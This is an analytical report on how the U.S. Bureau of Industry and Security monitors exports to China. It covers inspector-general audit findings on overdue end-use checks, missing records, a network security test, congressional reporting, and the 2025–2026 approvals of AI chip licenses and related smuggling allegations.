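BIS attributed the delays to its heavy workload at the height of the new sanctions on Russia. This may explain some of them, since the controls were new in fiscal 2022 and staff were adjusting. But the number of checks alone cannot explain the delays, because BIS made almost three times as many Russia-related checks in fiscal 2023, and specialists listed a larger share of the parties on time that year.

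The audit also covered the public Unverified List, where nomination is optional. BIS added no parties from the 29 unverified checks in fiscal 2022 and added parties from eight of the 65 in fiscal 2023. Specialists told the OIG that they should have nominated the parties from another 19 checks.

In one of these cases, in Hong Kong, a company that was supposedly the final recipient of a shipment did not respond to BIS's request for a check and had no premises there. The officer recommended adding it to the Unverified List, but no one nominated it, which supervisors blamed on staff turnover. An exporter who later screened the company against that list would have found no warning, although BIS had good reason to doubt that the company was genuine.

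### Why managers did not know

The Commerce Department OIG reported that BIS managers learned of the China backlog from the auditors. IMS-R cannot alert anyone when a check is overdue. Supervisors had to open each record to see its status, and BIS had no procedure requiring them to do so regularly. The OIG judged this oversight against Circular A-123, a directive from the White House budget office that requires agencies to maintain controls over their operations.

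The OIG relied on interviews with one specialist and with supervisors to explain why checks stayed open in 99 cases. Some checks may have stalled for reasons these few people did not know or mention, such as a specialist leaving or an officer's report getting lost. But whatever caused each delay, BIS did not notice because it did not routinely track the checks.

The missing alerts are a weak excuse. BIS gave the auditors records for all 642 verifications, and a supervisor could have sorted them by date once a month to find the old ones. The workload would have been modest, since the verifications averaged about 11 a month over five years. Even across all countries, BIS had 2,988 end-use checks in fiscal 2022 and 2023, or about 125 a month.

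The OIG had also warned managers earlier. It recalled in May 2026 that its March 2020 audit of end-use checks had found some checks open for years because they lacked a supervisor's final rating. BIS wrote guides in response, probably including the one that contains the five-day and ten-day limits, which it last updated eight months after the audit. BIS had therefore set deadlines without creating a way to check whether staff were meeting them.

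### Whether enforcement was inadequate

BIS received the draft China audit in February 2026 and replied in May. It did not dispute any of the figures and requested only one factual correction, that the report say BIS "conducts" law enforcement actions rather than merely supporting them. The Commerce Department OIG accepted the change.

BIS objected to the main conclusion, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of its enforcement work, although it agreed that the process needed improvement. The OIG replied that it had examined post-shipment verifications specifically, and that end-use checks are BIS's primary way of confirming that buyers have not diverted American goods.

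BIS is right that the OIG worded its conclusion too broadly. The OIG did not examine BIS's criminal investigations in China cases, penalties, nominations to the Entity List or checks before shipment. An agency could handle the results of its visits badly and still catch many smugglers through tips, intelligence or customs inspections. The OIG replied that it had looked only at verifications, which justifies only a narrower conclusion.

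The mismatch probably comes from how the audit developed. When the Commerce Department OIG announced the audit in July 2024, its stated objective was to assess the adequacy of BIS's actions to enforce export controls for China. The OIG later narrowed the work but kept the original objective and answered it in the same broad terms. Its web page for the audit gives only the broad conclusion, so people who read only that page will not learn that the finding concerns post-shipment verifications.

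In its objection, BIS understates how much the rest of its enforcement depends on these checks. When a specialist leaves a bad result unprocessed, investigators and licensing officers do not get the information. The failures the audit found therefore weakened other parts of enforcement as well, though nobody has measured by how much.

Evidence on those other parts is limited. In the Russia audit, the OIG planned to assess how BIS prosecutes violations, but dropped the question because BIS had closed only seven of 290 relevant cases. The OIG has published no comparable review for China. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* reports that penalties for violations are rising, while government training and outreach for exporters have slowed. Higher penalties support BIS's point that checks are not its only tool, but they may reflect a few large cases and do not show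 what share of violations BIS catches.

BIS also told the OIG that the current administration was taking "robust action" to fix weaknesses left by the last one. Most of the 642 approvals date from the Biden administration, though the earliest are from roughly the final 16 months of President Trump's first term. However, in CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, some former officials allege failures to act on evidence of chip smuggling under Howard Lutnick, the current administration's Commerce Secretary. These allegations concern the same weakness that the auditors found in BIS's records, a failure to act on information it already had.

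The audit supports a finding that BIS did not adequately track its verifications in China and Hong Kong or reliably act on their results. This is a serious failing, since BIS makes few of these visits and chooses them because it expects some risk. China enforcement as a whole may have been inadequate, but the OIG would have needed to examine investigations and penalties as well to establish that.

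### The recommendations and BIS's response

The Commerce Department OIG made two recommendations, and BIS agreed with both:

- Supervisors should routinely track each verification from approval to closure. They should confirm that specialists notify the officers, submit results on time and open any investigative leads.
- Supervisors should then report to the Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement on the status of all approved verifications, including open ones, and on whether staff have completed the follow-up.

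BIS's reply to the second recommendation was narrower than the request, because BIS promised the Assistant Secretary regular updates on the "outcomes" of verifications. A check that nobody has conducted or rated has no outcome, so updates limited to outcomes could leave out the cases the auditors found. BIS may have meant the word loosely, but its action plan should state that the updates will include open checks and how old they are.

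On the first recommendation, BIS said it would work with its information technology office. According to the OIG, BIS had no plans to add automatic notifications to IMS-R because it intended to overhaul its systems, including IMS-R. In March 2026, BIS had promised to program IMS-R to help supervisors confirm follow-up before closing a check, as the OIG had recommended in the Russia audit. That change would not reveal checks that never reach a supervisor. BIS could review a monthly list without waiting for new software.

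Salehi, the former inspector general, expects regular reports to leadership to create pressure for measurable enforcement results. Such reports would be better than leaving managers unaware of the backlog, but they could also encourage specialists to close checks too quickly, since accepting a weak explanation reduces the number of open checks as much as investigating it properly. Supervisors could guard against this by re-examining a sample of closed checks when they review the list of open ones.

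BIS had 60 days from June 23, 2026, or until August 22, to send the OIG an action plan. The OIG's web page for the audit shows no plan or later update, but BIS could have sent a plan that the OIG did not post there.

The Commerce Department OIG has since given the wider subject more prominence. Its priority areas for fiscal 2026 were technology and operations, core services and data, and spending. *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Department of Commerce* (2026), which the OIG published in October, lists safeguarding national security and American business interests first among three areas. An excerpt published by Targeted News Service calls this the department's primary management challenge for fiscal 2027.

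### The unreported second part

As of June 2026, the Commerce Department OIG had not yet reported on the other half of its China audit, which covers how BIS selects verifications for restricted items. No report on it appears among the audits the OIG listed for late July to late September, or among its newest publications in early November.

Because the OIG promised a report only if it found something, the lack of a report could mean that the work is unfinished, that the auditors found no problems, or that they dropped the question. The Commerce Department OIG's *Office of Audit and Evaluation FY 2026 Work Plan* (2026), dated March 12, lists one BIS project, on oversight of advanced computing exports to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. But the plan also omits the Russia and China audits that the OIG was then finishing, so a project's absence from it does not show that the work was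 completed or dropped.

A short public notice that the second part had ended without findings would be useful. The Russia audit covers the specialists' general methods but does not show whether they select enough of the restricted items going to China, including advanced chips.

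## The quality and security of the records

BIS managers learned of the backlog of China checks from auditors, although the records were in BIS's own case management system. To judge how well it monitors exports, BIS needs three sets of records and a way to connect them:

| Record | Where it is | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| License files | CUESS and USXPORTS | The items, buyer, use and conditions that BIS approved | Whether the exporter shipped anything |
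| Shipment filings | The export filing system that Customs runs | What the exporter declared, and when and to whom it was sent | What the buyer did with the goods |
| End-use check files | IMS-R | What the officer found, the rating and any follow-up | Buyers that nobody visited |

Suppose BIS licenses the sale of 1,000 chips to a company in Shenzhen, and an officer later counts 200 there. From the license file alone, 800 would appear to be missing. If the shipment filings show that the exporter has sent only 600 so far, 400 are unaccounted for. The officer might then explain in the report that the company keeps those 400 at a second site.

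BIS needs the same connections to answer broader questions, such as what share of licensed chips its officers have seen, or whether it approved new sales to buyers that had failed a check.

### Missing documents

In its May 2026 audit of the Russia and Belarus controls (OIG-26-019-A), the Commerce Department OIG tested the third set of records. Of the 157 end-use checks it reviewed, 111 (71 percent) lacked shipping records or other supporting evidence in IMS-R. The checks did not mainly concern China, but BIS uses the same system for China.

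When the auditors asked for the missing material, specialists supplied additional documents for 79 of the 111 checks. They could find nothing for seven checks, not even the officer's trip report. The OIG did not explain what happened with the remaining 25.

Only 25 of the 157 checks were favorable, so most of the checks with missing documents were problem cases. Even if all 25 lacked documents, at least 86 of the other 132 (65 percent) must have too. BIS is most likely to need evidence in those cases, since they can lead to an investigation or a place on a public list.

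Most of the gaps probably did not break a BIS rule. The targeting guidelines require a trip report in IMS-R but do not explicitly require shipping records, photographs or other evidence from the visit. The OIG judged the files against GAO's internal control standards, which call for documentation.

The seven missing trip reports are more serious, because BIS's guidelines did require them and a second visit cannot replace them. If the buyer has since moved the item, a new inspection will not show what the first officer saw.

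Before a visit, specialists try to collect a copy of the license with its conditions, the export filing, an invoice or bill of lading, and a description of the product. Some specialists kept invoices, sales contracts and emails outside IMS-R, where a colleague taking over the case might not find them. This is a real risk because the bureau has recently lost about a fifth of its staff.

### How thin files weaken a rating

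A supervisor relies on the trip report in IMS-R to set the final rating of each check. The Commerce Department OIG found that specialists sometimes left out photographs, emails or shipping documents when they submitted a check for closure.

For example, an officer might report seeing the licensed test equipment at a plant in Hong Kong and recommend a favorable rating. If the invoice lists two units and the officer's photograph shows one, a supervisor who has the report but not those two records will probably approve the rating without asking about the second unit. Without a copy of the license, the supervisor also cannot tell whether the officer checked each condition.

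The OIG wrote that the gaps raised "significant concerns about the accuracy and legitimacy of final ratings", but it did not identify any wrong ratings. The auditors had set out to verify that documents supported every unfavorable and unverified rating. The OIG did not publish how many ratings lacked that support. Supervisors approved ratings on incomplete files, but the evidence does not show how often they made a mistake.

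Trip reports also matter for later audits. In 2004, GAO learned from officers' own reports that they had rated 62 checks favorable without seeing the item. Auditors cannot test a check this way if its report is missing.

The OIG recommended that BIS keep supporting documents in one place and record any change to a final rating. It also wanted staff to explain in the file why they had not carried out a recommended action. This would have required an explanation in the Hong Kong case described earlier, where nobody acted on the officer's recommendation. BIS agreed to these changes.

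### Why BIS cannot easily see trends

BIS acknowledges in its targeting guidelines that its enforcement analysts need better reporting tools to analyze trends. According to the Commerce Department OIG, BIS has "no real ability to measure how successfully end-use checks contribute" to compliance with export controls.

BIS could identify some simple trends. The auditors obtained records of 2,988 checks from IMS-R and counted the Russia-related ratings by year, which BIS could also do in a spreadsheet. Finding out whether problems with chip shipments to Hong Kong were becoming more common would be much harder, because BIS would have to match each check to a shipment and to any license for it. IMS-R cannot merge these sources.

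Manual data entry makes it harder to match records of the same company. If one specialist enters a company's English name and another enters a transliteration of its Chinese name, the company can look like two buyers with one unverified check each. BIS might then miss that a single buyer had failed to cooperate twice. If the system also lacks alerts for overdue checks, managers must rely on individual employees to notice them.

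### Why the auditors still used the data

The Commerce Department OIG nevertheless judged the IMS-R data "sufficiently reliable to support the findings and conclusions". It based this judgment on electronic testing and interviews with BIS officials who knew the data.

The missing documents don't contradict this. The auditors used the data mainly to establish how many checks BIS had done, which ratings supervisors had entered, when they had closed the checks and whether there was an investigative lead. A record's closing date, for example, can be correct even if its photographs are missing. The auditors were also looking for missing documents, among other problems, so discovering that some were missing did not undermine the audit.

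But data can be reliable enough for one purpose and not for another. The records are good evidence that BIS rated 38 Russia-related checks unfavorable, but weaker evidence that exactly 38 involved noncompliance. BIS's argument that a "non-favorable" rate of almost 20 percent demonstrated the checks' effectiveness depended on the ratings being correct.

The auditors also relied on IMS-R to identify which checks concerned Russia or Belarus. Electronic tests can usually find blank fields, duplicates and impossible dates, but they are unlikely to find a check that a specialist recorded under the wrong country. The OIG did not describe its tests in enough detail to show whether it had looked for such errors.

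The unreliable opening and closing dates that the OIG found in its 2020 audit call for some caution, although BIS's later data-entry guides may have reduced such errors.

### The 2025 security test

The records also have to be secure, because a license application contains an exporter's prices, customers and product details, and BIS's files can reveal which foreign companies it suspects. In July 2023, hackers based in China broke into Commerce Department email accounts, including those of the Secretary and BIS.

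The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS Needs to Improve Its Incident Response Capabilities to Handle Sophisticated Cyberattacks* (2025) describes a test of three BIS export control networks, one of which hosted an application that BIS uses to process export licenses. The auditors simulated an intruder who was already inside the networks, or an employee misusing access. The test assessed how well BIS could detect and stop such a person, but not how easily an outsider could get in.

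BIS detected none of the simulated activity on one network. On the other two, it noticed nothing until the auditors deliberately set off alerts about nine days after they began. BIS then tried to shut the auditors out but did not fully remove their access.

The auditors also copied more than 100,000 fictitious personal and business records out of the networks. BIS discovered this only four days later, when it analyzed the incident.

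One weakness was that users of the licensing application could see license files outside their own areas of responsibility. BIS management confirmed that the system could not restrict their access. Some employees need broad access for investigations, but without any restriction, an intruder with one account could read all the sensitive trade data in the application.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General made 13 recommendations, including better monitoring software, active searches for intruders, detailed response procedures, controls on sensitive data leaving the networks, and tighter management of accounts and passwords. BIS agreed with all 13. According to FedScoop's *Watchdog*, BIS wrote in May 2025 that it had already acted on some of them and had plans for the others.

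The test is strong evidence that BIS's detection was weak, because the auditors observed its response directly. It does not show that a foreign government exploited the same weaknesses. The OIG did not report altering any license or end-use check records, so the test is better evidence of the risk of theft than of the risk of falsified data. The OIG withheld the names of the networks, and its report does not establish whether IMS-R was on any of them.

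The findings complicate GAO's recommendation that BIS give the Departments of Defense, Energy and State access to all relevant information on each license application. Opening every file to every reviewer would help reviewers but would also let an intruder take more from a single account. BIS could reduce that risk by giving reviewers everything relevant to their assigned applications and limiting their access to the rest, but its current licensing software cannot do this.

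### What Congress receives

The *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which President Trump signed on August 19, 2025, gave Congress a regular source of licensing data. It requires the Secretary of Commerce to report each year, if funding is available, to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) describes the act as a response to congressional concern about the transparency of BIS's licensing, particularly for restricted companies in countries such as China and Russia.

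The report covers license applications, other requests for authorization, and end-use checks from the preceding year:

| What BIS must report | Related information the law does not require |
|---|---|
| The applicant, the buyer and the buyer's location | What the reviewing agencies recommended |
| A brief description of the item, including its classification number | A separate figure for quantity |
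| An estimated value | What the exporter actually shipped |
| The decision and the date of the application | The date of the decision |
| The date, location and result of end-use checks | Whether BIS followed up on a bad result |

The committees cannot use the report to calculate processing times because it omits the date of the decision. Its estimated values could also mislead them, since exporters often ship much less than a license allows.

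The law's larger limitation is that it covers only buyers that are located in a country under a U.S. arms embargo, such as China, and are also on either the Entity List or the Military End-User List, a BIS list of companies it considers military buyers. It does not cover licenses for a Chinese company on neither list, even if the Defense Department has designated that company as a Chinese military company, or licenses for a listed company's office in Singapore. The law also omits the Unverified List, so a company that BIS put there after a failed check would appear in the report only if it was also on one of the other two lists.

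BIS now grants few licenses involving companies on the Entity List, so the report could contain few approvals even in a year when BIS approved large sales to other Chinese buyers.

Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* notes that Congress could already request all this information. The law adds a requirement that BIS supply it every year without being asked. This should make it easier to compare years, because the contents will not depend on what a particular member of Congress requested.

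The first report was due by August 19, 2026, but there is no public confirmation that BIS delivered it. This is weak evidence that BIS missed the deadline, because the law exempts everything except the aggregate statistics from public disclosure. The license records described in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) may have come from the annual report, but the committee did not say whether they did.

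Members of Congress were still making separate demands for data shortly before the deadline. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026), dated July 23, announced that Senator Elizabeth Warren had used a legal power to require information on how AI chip controls for China are enforced. Such requests would have been needed even if the annual report had arrived on time, because it would not cover chips going to unlisted buyers.

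BIS should publish the aggregate statistics, which the law does not require it to keep confidential. They would show the public how many applications for listed companies BIS had approved and refused, without identifying individual exporters.

### Replacing the systems

BIS relies on systems developed in 2006 and 2008, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge*. The conservative think tank argues that these systems cannot handle the current number of license applications.

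The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2025 Congressional Budget Submission* (2024) proposed to begin replacing these systems, under the heading "BIS System Modernization". Heritage puts the proposed increase at $122,000, but the $3.5 million that GAO reported is more plausible, since $122,000 would barely pay for one engineer. Congress did not raise BIS's overall funding that year.

The next budget request, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), had no separate item for the work. It proposed only two program increases, $106 million for enforcement and $6 million for specialized engineers and related staff. BIS could still have paid for new systems from its existing budget. It was able to introduce new software for at least one program, having opened an online portal in March 2025 for companies affected by its rule on connected cars.

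In his July 2026 testimony on the fiscal 2027 request, Kessler asked to increase enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million. He also requested $11.7 million for engineers and technical experts and $20 million for investigations of imports that may threaten national security. He did not mention replacing BIS's computer systems. Some of the enforcement money could go to software, but he did not commit to that.

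BIS has told the OIG that it intends to overhaul its systems, but its public statements give no completion date or full cost.

Members of Congress have proposed a more definite plan. H.R. 4920, a House bill introduced in August 2025, would require BIS to modernize its systems through fiscal 2030 (CongressDocket, *To require modernization of information technology systems and applications*). In June 2026, Representative Jason Crow proposed adding similar text to a larger bill (Crow, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33*).

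Crow's amendment calls for a single environment that would manage cases, analyze trade data and share information with other agencies. It would address many of the problems GAO and the OIG found, but while the amendment requires BIS to modernize its systems ("shall"), it only recommends creating the single environment ("should").

The amendment would authorize $25 million a year for fiscal 2026 to 2029, or $100 million in total. But the money would come out of BIS's appropriation instead of being added to it. In fiscal 2026, $25 million would have been about 11 percent of BIS's $235 million budget. Only three months of that fiscal year were left when Crow offered the amendment.

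BIS can require specialists to upload trip reports, invoices and photographs to IMS-R without waiting for new software. It should do this before moving to a new system, because missing documents may be harder to find after more staff have left. BIS would also have to fix duplicate company names and unreliable dates during the move, or the new system would produce trends from the same faulty records.

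## The AI chip licenses of 2025 and 2026 measured against the audits

No published audit covers the licenses BIS has granted since August 2025 to export advanced AI chips to China, because the OIG's samples of China licenses and verifications end before then. The audits still help in judging the newer licenses, which depend on the same reviews, visits and records that the auditors tested.

The largest known approvals are for Nvidia's H200, a chip for training and running AI models, and comparable chips from AMD. President Trump cleared H200 sales to China in December 2025, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). The United States still bars direct exports of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China.

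### From presumption of denial to case-by-case review

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on January 15. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (a measure of computing power) under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify. Exporters still need a license, which the bureau can refuse.

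The change covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Chips shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to China still face a presumption of denial, so Nvidia has to bring its Taiwanese-made H200s to the United States first. In a November 2026 letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal wrote that the government collects a 25 percent tariff when the chips arrive. They called the arrangement an apparent export tax, which would be unconstitutional.

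The detour through the United States helps with monitoring because the exporter has to file an export record, which BIS specialists can search. A direct shipment from Taiwan would not create one.

### What each condition depends on

To get case-by-case review, the exporter must provide a set of certifications and supporting information. Each depends on a step that auditors have examined to some degree, except the laboratory test:

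| What the exporter must provide | What BIS needs to do | What auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's specifications and the number shipped to American customers | Check that the application is complete and accurate | The OIG confirmed that certain fields contained data in 76 approved applications, but did not describe testing figures like these. |
| Evidence that the sale will not delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers need | Judge market data, which takes industry knowledge | A 2024 Commerce assessment identified a need for more technical experts. GAO found that BIS could not show how it set its staffing requests. |
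| Evidence that exports to China and Macau will not exceed half of shipments to American customers | Add up shipments under different licenses | The OIG found that IMS-R could not combine data from several sources. |
| Confirmation that no military user or company on the Entity List will receive the chips or use them remotely | Investigate the buyer and its customers | The OIG found no improper approvals in its sample. GAO found that reviewing agencies lacked ready access to BIS's reports on buyers. |
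| The buyer's procedures for screening remote users, and a list of intended users from China and seven other places | Test whether the procedures work | The OIG found that BIS had no program for assessing companies' internal controls on deemed exports. |
| Assurance that a buyer renting out computing power will not give undisclosed users the models trained on the chips | Inspect records of use | In 2004, nine of 25 companies told GAO that officials had not tried to verify license conditions. BIS later changed its instructions. |
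| A description of the buyer's physical security | Visit the site | Officers never made 23 of the 642 verifications for China and Hong Kong that BIS approved in fiscal 2020 to 2024. |
| An independent laboratory test before each shipment | Confirm the laboratory's independence and receive its results | No published audit covers this step. |

The laboratory test is probably the easiest condition to enforce. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in the sale. It can test a representative sample from each batch instead of every chip. BIS does not need China's permission for any of this. But the test shows only that the chip is no more powerful than the exporter stated, and provides no information about the buyer.

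BIS cannot apply the limit on China's share by checking each license separately. Suppose Nvidia has shipped one million H200s to American customers, so that 500,000 may go to China, and applies to sell 200,000 to each of three Chinese companies. Each sale fits within the limit, but together they exceed it by 100,000. BIS therefore needs a running total across all licenses. It also needs to know how many chips exporters have shipped, because approvals alone do not count toward the limit.

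Remote use is the hardest condition to check. A buyer in Beijing could truthfully list its intended customers in January and add a military customer in June without creating a new shipping record that would alert BIS.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that it would "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications, by whatever methods it considers appropriate. It did not say how often it would check or who would do the work. An exporter may also qualify for case-by-case review by promising to submit the certification later, as long as it does so before shipping. BIS then has to notice if the certification never arrives. Managers missed a similar problem with overdue end-use checks until auditors pointed it out.

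BIS does not appear to have studied closely how long the paperwork would take. It predicted that exporters would submit about 100 more license applications a year and spend a total of 28.3 hours on them. That is about 17 minutes per application, which is very little time to collect sales data, describe a foreign data center's security and list its remote customers. GAO had already criticized BIS for not knowing how long its own staff's tasks took.

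### Approved chips and shipped chips

On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records that BIS normally keeps confidential. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that exporters asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS approved the sale of more than 879,000. It does not claim that exporters shipped the approved chips.

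The headlines CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) and Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) accurately describe the government's permission. But both refer to sales, so a reader could easily conclude that Chinese companies had bought and received the chips.

By contrast, the BIS tables, dated May 11, 2026, label the approved transactions "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). On July 14, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "very few shipments" under the licenses, and called the quantity "trivial". By November, Nvidia was saying that it had stopped shipping H200s to China, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026).

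These accounts suggest that exporters shipped a small number of chips after the date of the tables. Kessler and Nvidia both have an interest in the question, and neither gave a figure. BIS could settle it by publishing a total from the export filings, without naming any buyer.

J News Network gives exact totals of 879,868 chips approved and 3,444,160 requested, an approval rate of about 26 percent. The remaining 74 percent may include chips in pending requests and chips cut from requests that BIS approved for smaller quantities, so it is not a refusal rate. Neither percentage can be compared with the 74 percent of China applications that BIS approved in fiscal 2018 to 2022, because that rate counts applications instead of chips.

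EconoTimes lists the main buyers, including purchases through subsidiaries:

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – | 75,000 |
| DiDi | – | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 | – | 4,000 |

These companies account for 572,000 chips, or about 65 percent of the total. The recurring figure of 75,000 suggests BIS capped what each supplier could sell to each buyer. In December 2025, for example, Nvidia applied to sell 445,000 H200s to Tencent, but the tables show 75,000. A cap limits the computing power one buyer can obtain, but BIS still has to verify where the chips go.

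### Inspecting 75,000 chips

At eight chips to a server, 75,000 chips would fill about 9,400 servers. An officer could not examine them all during a short visit but could check a random sample. If the officer picked 300 chips at random from a complete list of serial numbers and found every one, BIS could say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 750 chips, or 1 percent of the total, were missing that day.

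The method depends on the list, but none of the certifications in the January rule requires the exporter to give BIS serial numbers. BIS could require them as a license condition. If the buyer chose which servers to show, finding 300 chips would prove little about the other 74,700. Even a random sample would not reveal who had been using the chips over the network.

BIS could visit every major buyer without much difficulty. Quaggin reports that BIS had approved about ten Chinese companies, while it approved 174 verifications for China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2024. The number of visits therefore limits BIS less on these licenses than on exports to China as a whole. The quality of each visit and what BIS does with the result matter more, so the OIG's 2026 findings on follow-up are relevant here.

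### Whether BIS knew the buyers

Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. Their listing does not prove that BIS broke its own January rule, which excludes military users as the EAR define them and companies on the Entity List, but does not mention the Defense Department's list. The Defense Department added some of the buyers to its list only after BIS had approved their licenses, according to Bloomberg Law reporting cited in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

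An auditor who checked only whether these approvals complied with the regulations might therefore find nothing wrong. Whether BIS should approve sales of such chips to companies that another department associates with the Chinese military is a policy question, and the OIG and GAO have usually left policy questions to others.

Other allegations concern facts that auditors could check. Wyden and Neal's letter alleged that BIS had approved sales to "cutout" companies with no physical presence at their listed addresses, and that it had shown a "profound lack of due diligence". The OIG's 2024 audit is weak evidence against these claims, because its auditors did not describe checking any addresses themselves. An officer could have visited the addresses before BIS approved the licenses, but BIS makes few such checks.

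The House committee also said that Nvidia had asked to rely on possible smuggling fronts to facilitate sales. According to J News Network, the committee based its concern on public reports about three companies that appeared on several Nvidia applications. Their appearance on the applications does not show that BIS approved their role. It would be more damaging if BIS had approved it while holding an unfavorable report on one of the companies that the other agencies had not seen. Given GAO's findings, this could have happened, but there is no public evidence that it did.

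The Commerce Department defended its approach by citing the January rule, which it said adds significant national security requirements. Nvidia described its approvals as "subject to strict conditions and limited volumes". Both statements concern the terms of the licenses, not how well BIS verified the information it received.

The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressured staff to speed up H200 approvals. Others complained that he had created a bottleneck by insisting on reviewing nearly every license. Both accounts could be true, because a leader who closely controls individual decisions can delay most of them and hurry a few.

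A quick approval is not necessarily improper, since staff may have had all the information they needed. The OIG's eight tests would be of little help in detecting an improper one, because an officer can fill in every field, refer the application to every agency and obtain the second signature while under pressure to approve it. Auditors would have to interview the staff and compare their initial assessments with the final decisions.

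### Chinese-owned companies outside China

Under BIS's May 2026 guidance, exporters need a license to supply advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies abroad, such as a subsidiary in Singapore. It is disputed whether the guidance closed a gap or restated an existing requirement.

The rules of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) support the second view. The January rule "maintains" a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies abroad, which would have been pointless if exporters did not need a license to supply them. BIS also described its November 2026 rule on data centers as a "logical extension of existing controls" on companies with Chinese headquarters or parents.

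The argument for a gap is that the AI Diffusion Rule was still in the regulations although BIS was not enforcing it, so an exporter could reasonably have been unsure which requirements for foreign subsidiaries still applied. BIS probably has the better legal argument, but there may still have been a gap in practice if exporters believed they could ship without a license.

The audits cannot show whether that happened, because the OIG counted exports by destination, not by the recipient's owner. A specialist looking for such a shipment has to know who owns the recipient, and shipping records may not name the parent company. BIS could search more effectively if it linked export filings to ownership data.

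### Renting computing power abroad

A Chinese company can use advanced chips without owning them by renting computing power from a data center in another country. The interim final rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published on November 19, 2026, requires a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if the exporter knows the center will provide a significant volume of computing power to a company with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese parent. BIS reviews these applications case by case.

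The rule also applies after the sale. If a data center in Brazil has the chips and later starts supplying a Chinese company on that scale, the owner or operator must get a license. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers, are exempt.

BIS specialists usually find suspicious exports by searching shipping records, but a data center that takes on a new customer ships nothing. BIS would have to learn of the change from the company, an informant or intelligence. The rule requires chip exporters, foreign chip factories and data centers to investigate their customers' ownership, so BIS again depends heavily on companies' internal procedures.

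Data centers that were already providing these services have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. BIS took an average of 62 days to process an application in 2025. At that rate, an operator would have to apply by about December 17, 2026, to get a decision in time. A complicated application could take longer, and the new rule will increase the number of pending applications. Operators that miss the deadline could face restrictions on future exports, even if BIS caused part of the delay.

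The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempted American-owned companies from the rule's new license requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries if they submit certain reports. These reports can help BIS only if it reads them, and it had failed to read the technical reports that the OIG examined in 2006.

### The stalled smuggling cases

The most serious recent allegations concern investigations rather than licenses. In December, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) went further than the earlier CBS News report of inaction under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. One source said cases had "died inside Commerce" and department investigators had turned to the FBI.

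Megaspeed, a computing company in Singapore, has drawn much of the attention. It has bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's AI chips since June 2024, according to a letter from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Coons that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published. The senators cited reports that the Justice Department was investigating whether the company had diverted chips to China.

The lawmakers' letters differ on what happened to Commerce's own investigation. Wyden and Neal cited reports that the department had suspended it after Nvidia contacted officials. Warren and Coons wrote that Commerce had reportedly transferred it to the Justice Department, and that it had been altered after Nvidia and Commerce communicated. A transfer could have been routine, since the Justice Department prosecutes criminal cases, but stopping or narrowing the investigation at a company's request would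 be much harder to justify.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also said that Treasury, Defense, State and the U.S. Trade Representative had for months supported adding Megaspeed to the Entity List, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Dec. 10 on Nvidia Chip Export Case* (2026). Commerce chairs the committee that makes those decisions. If Bessent's account is right, the other agencies had enough information to reach a view, so the delay had a different cause from the licensing problem GAO found, in which agencies lacked information that BIS held.

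The OIG's June 2026 audit neither supports nor refutes the CBS allegations, because it concerned follow-up that managers had failed to track. CBS's sources describe senior officials obstructing active investigations. Managers who deliberately stop a case already know it has stopped, so they do not need an alert.

To test the allegations, auditors could search IMS-R to find when work on a case stopped, then ask who decided to stop it. They would also need emails and interviews, because an inactive case may be waiting for evidence.

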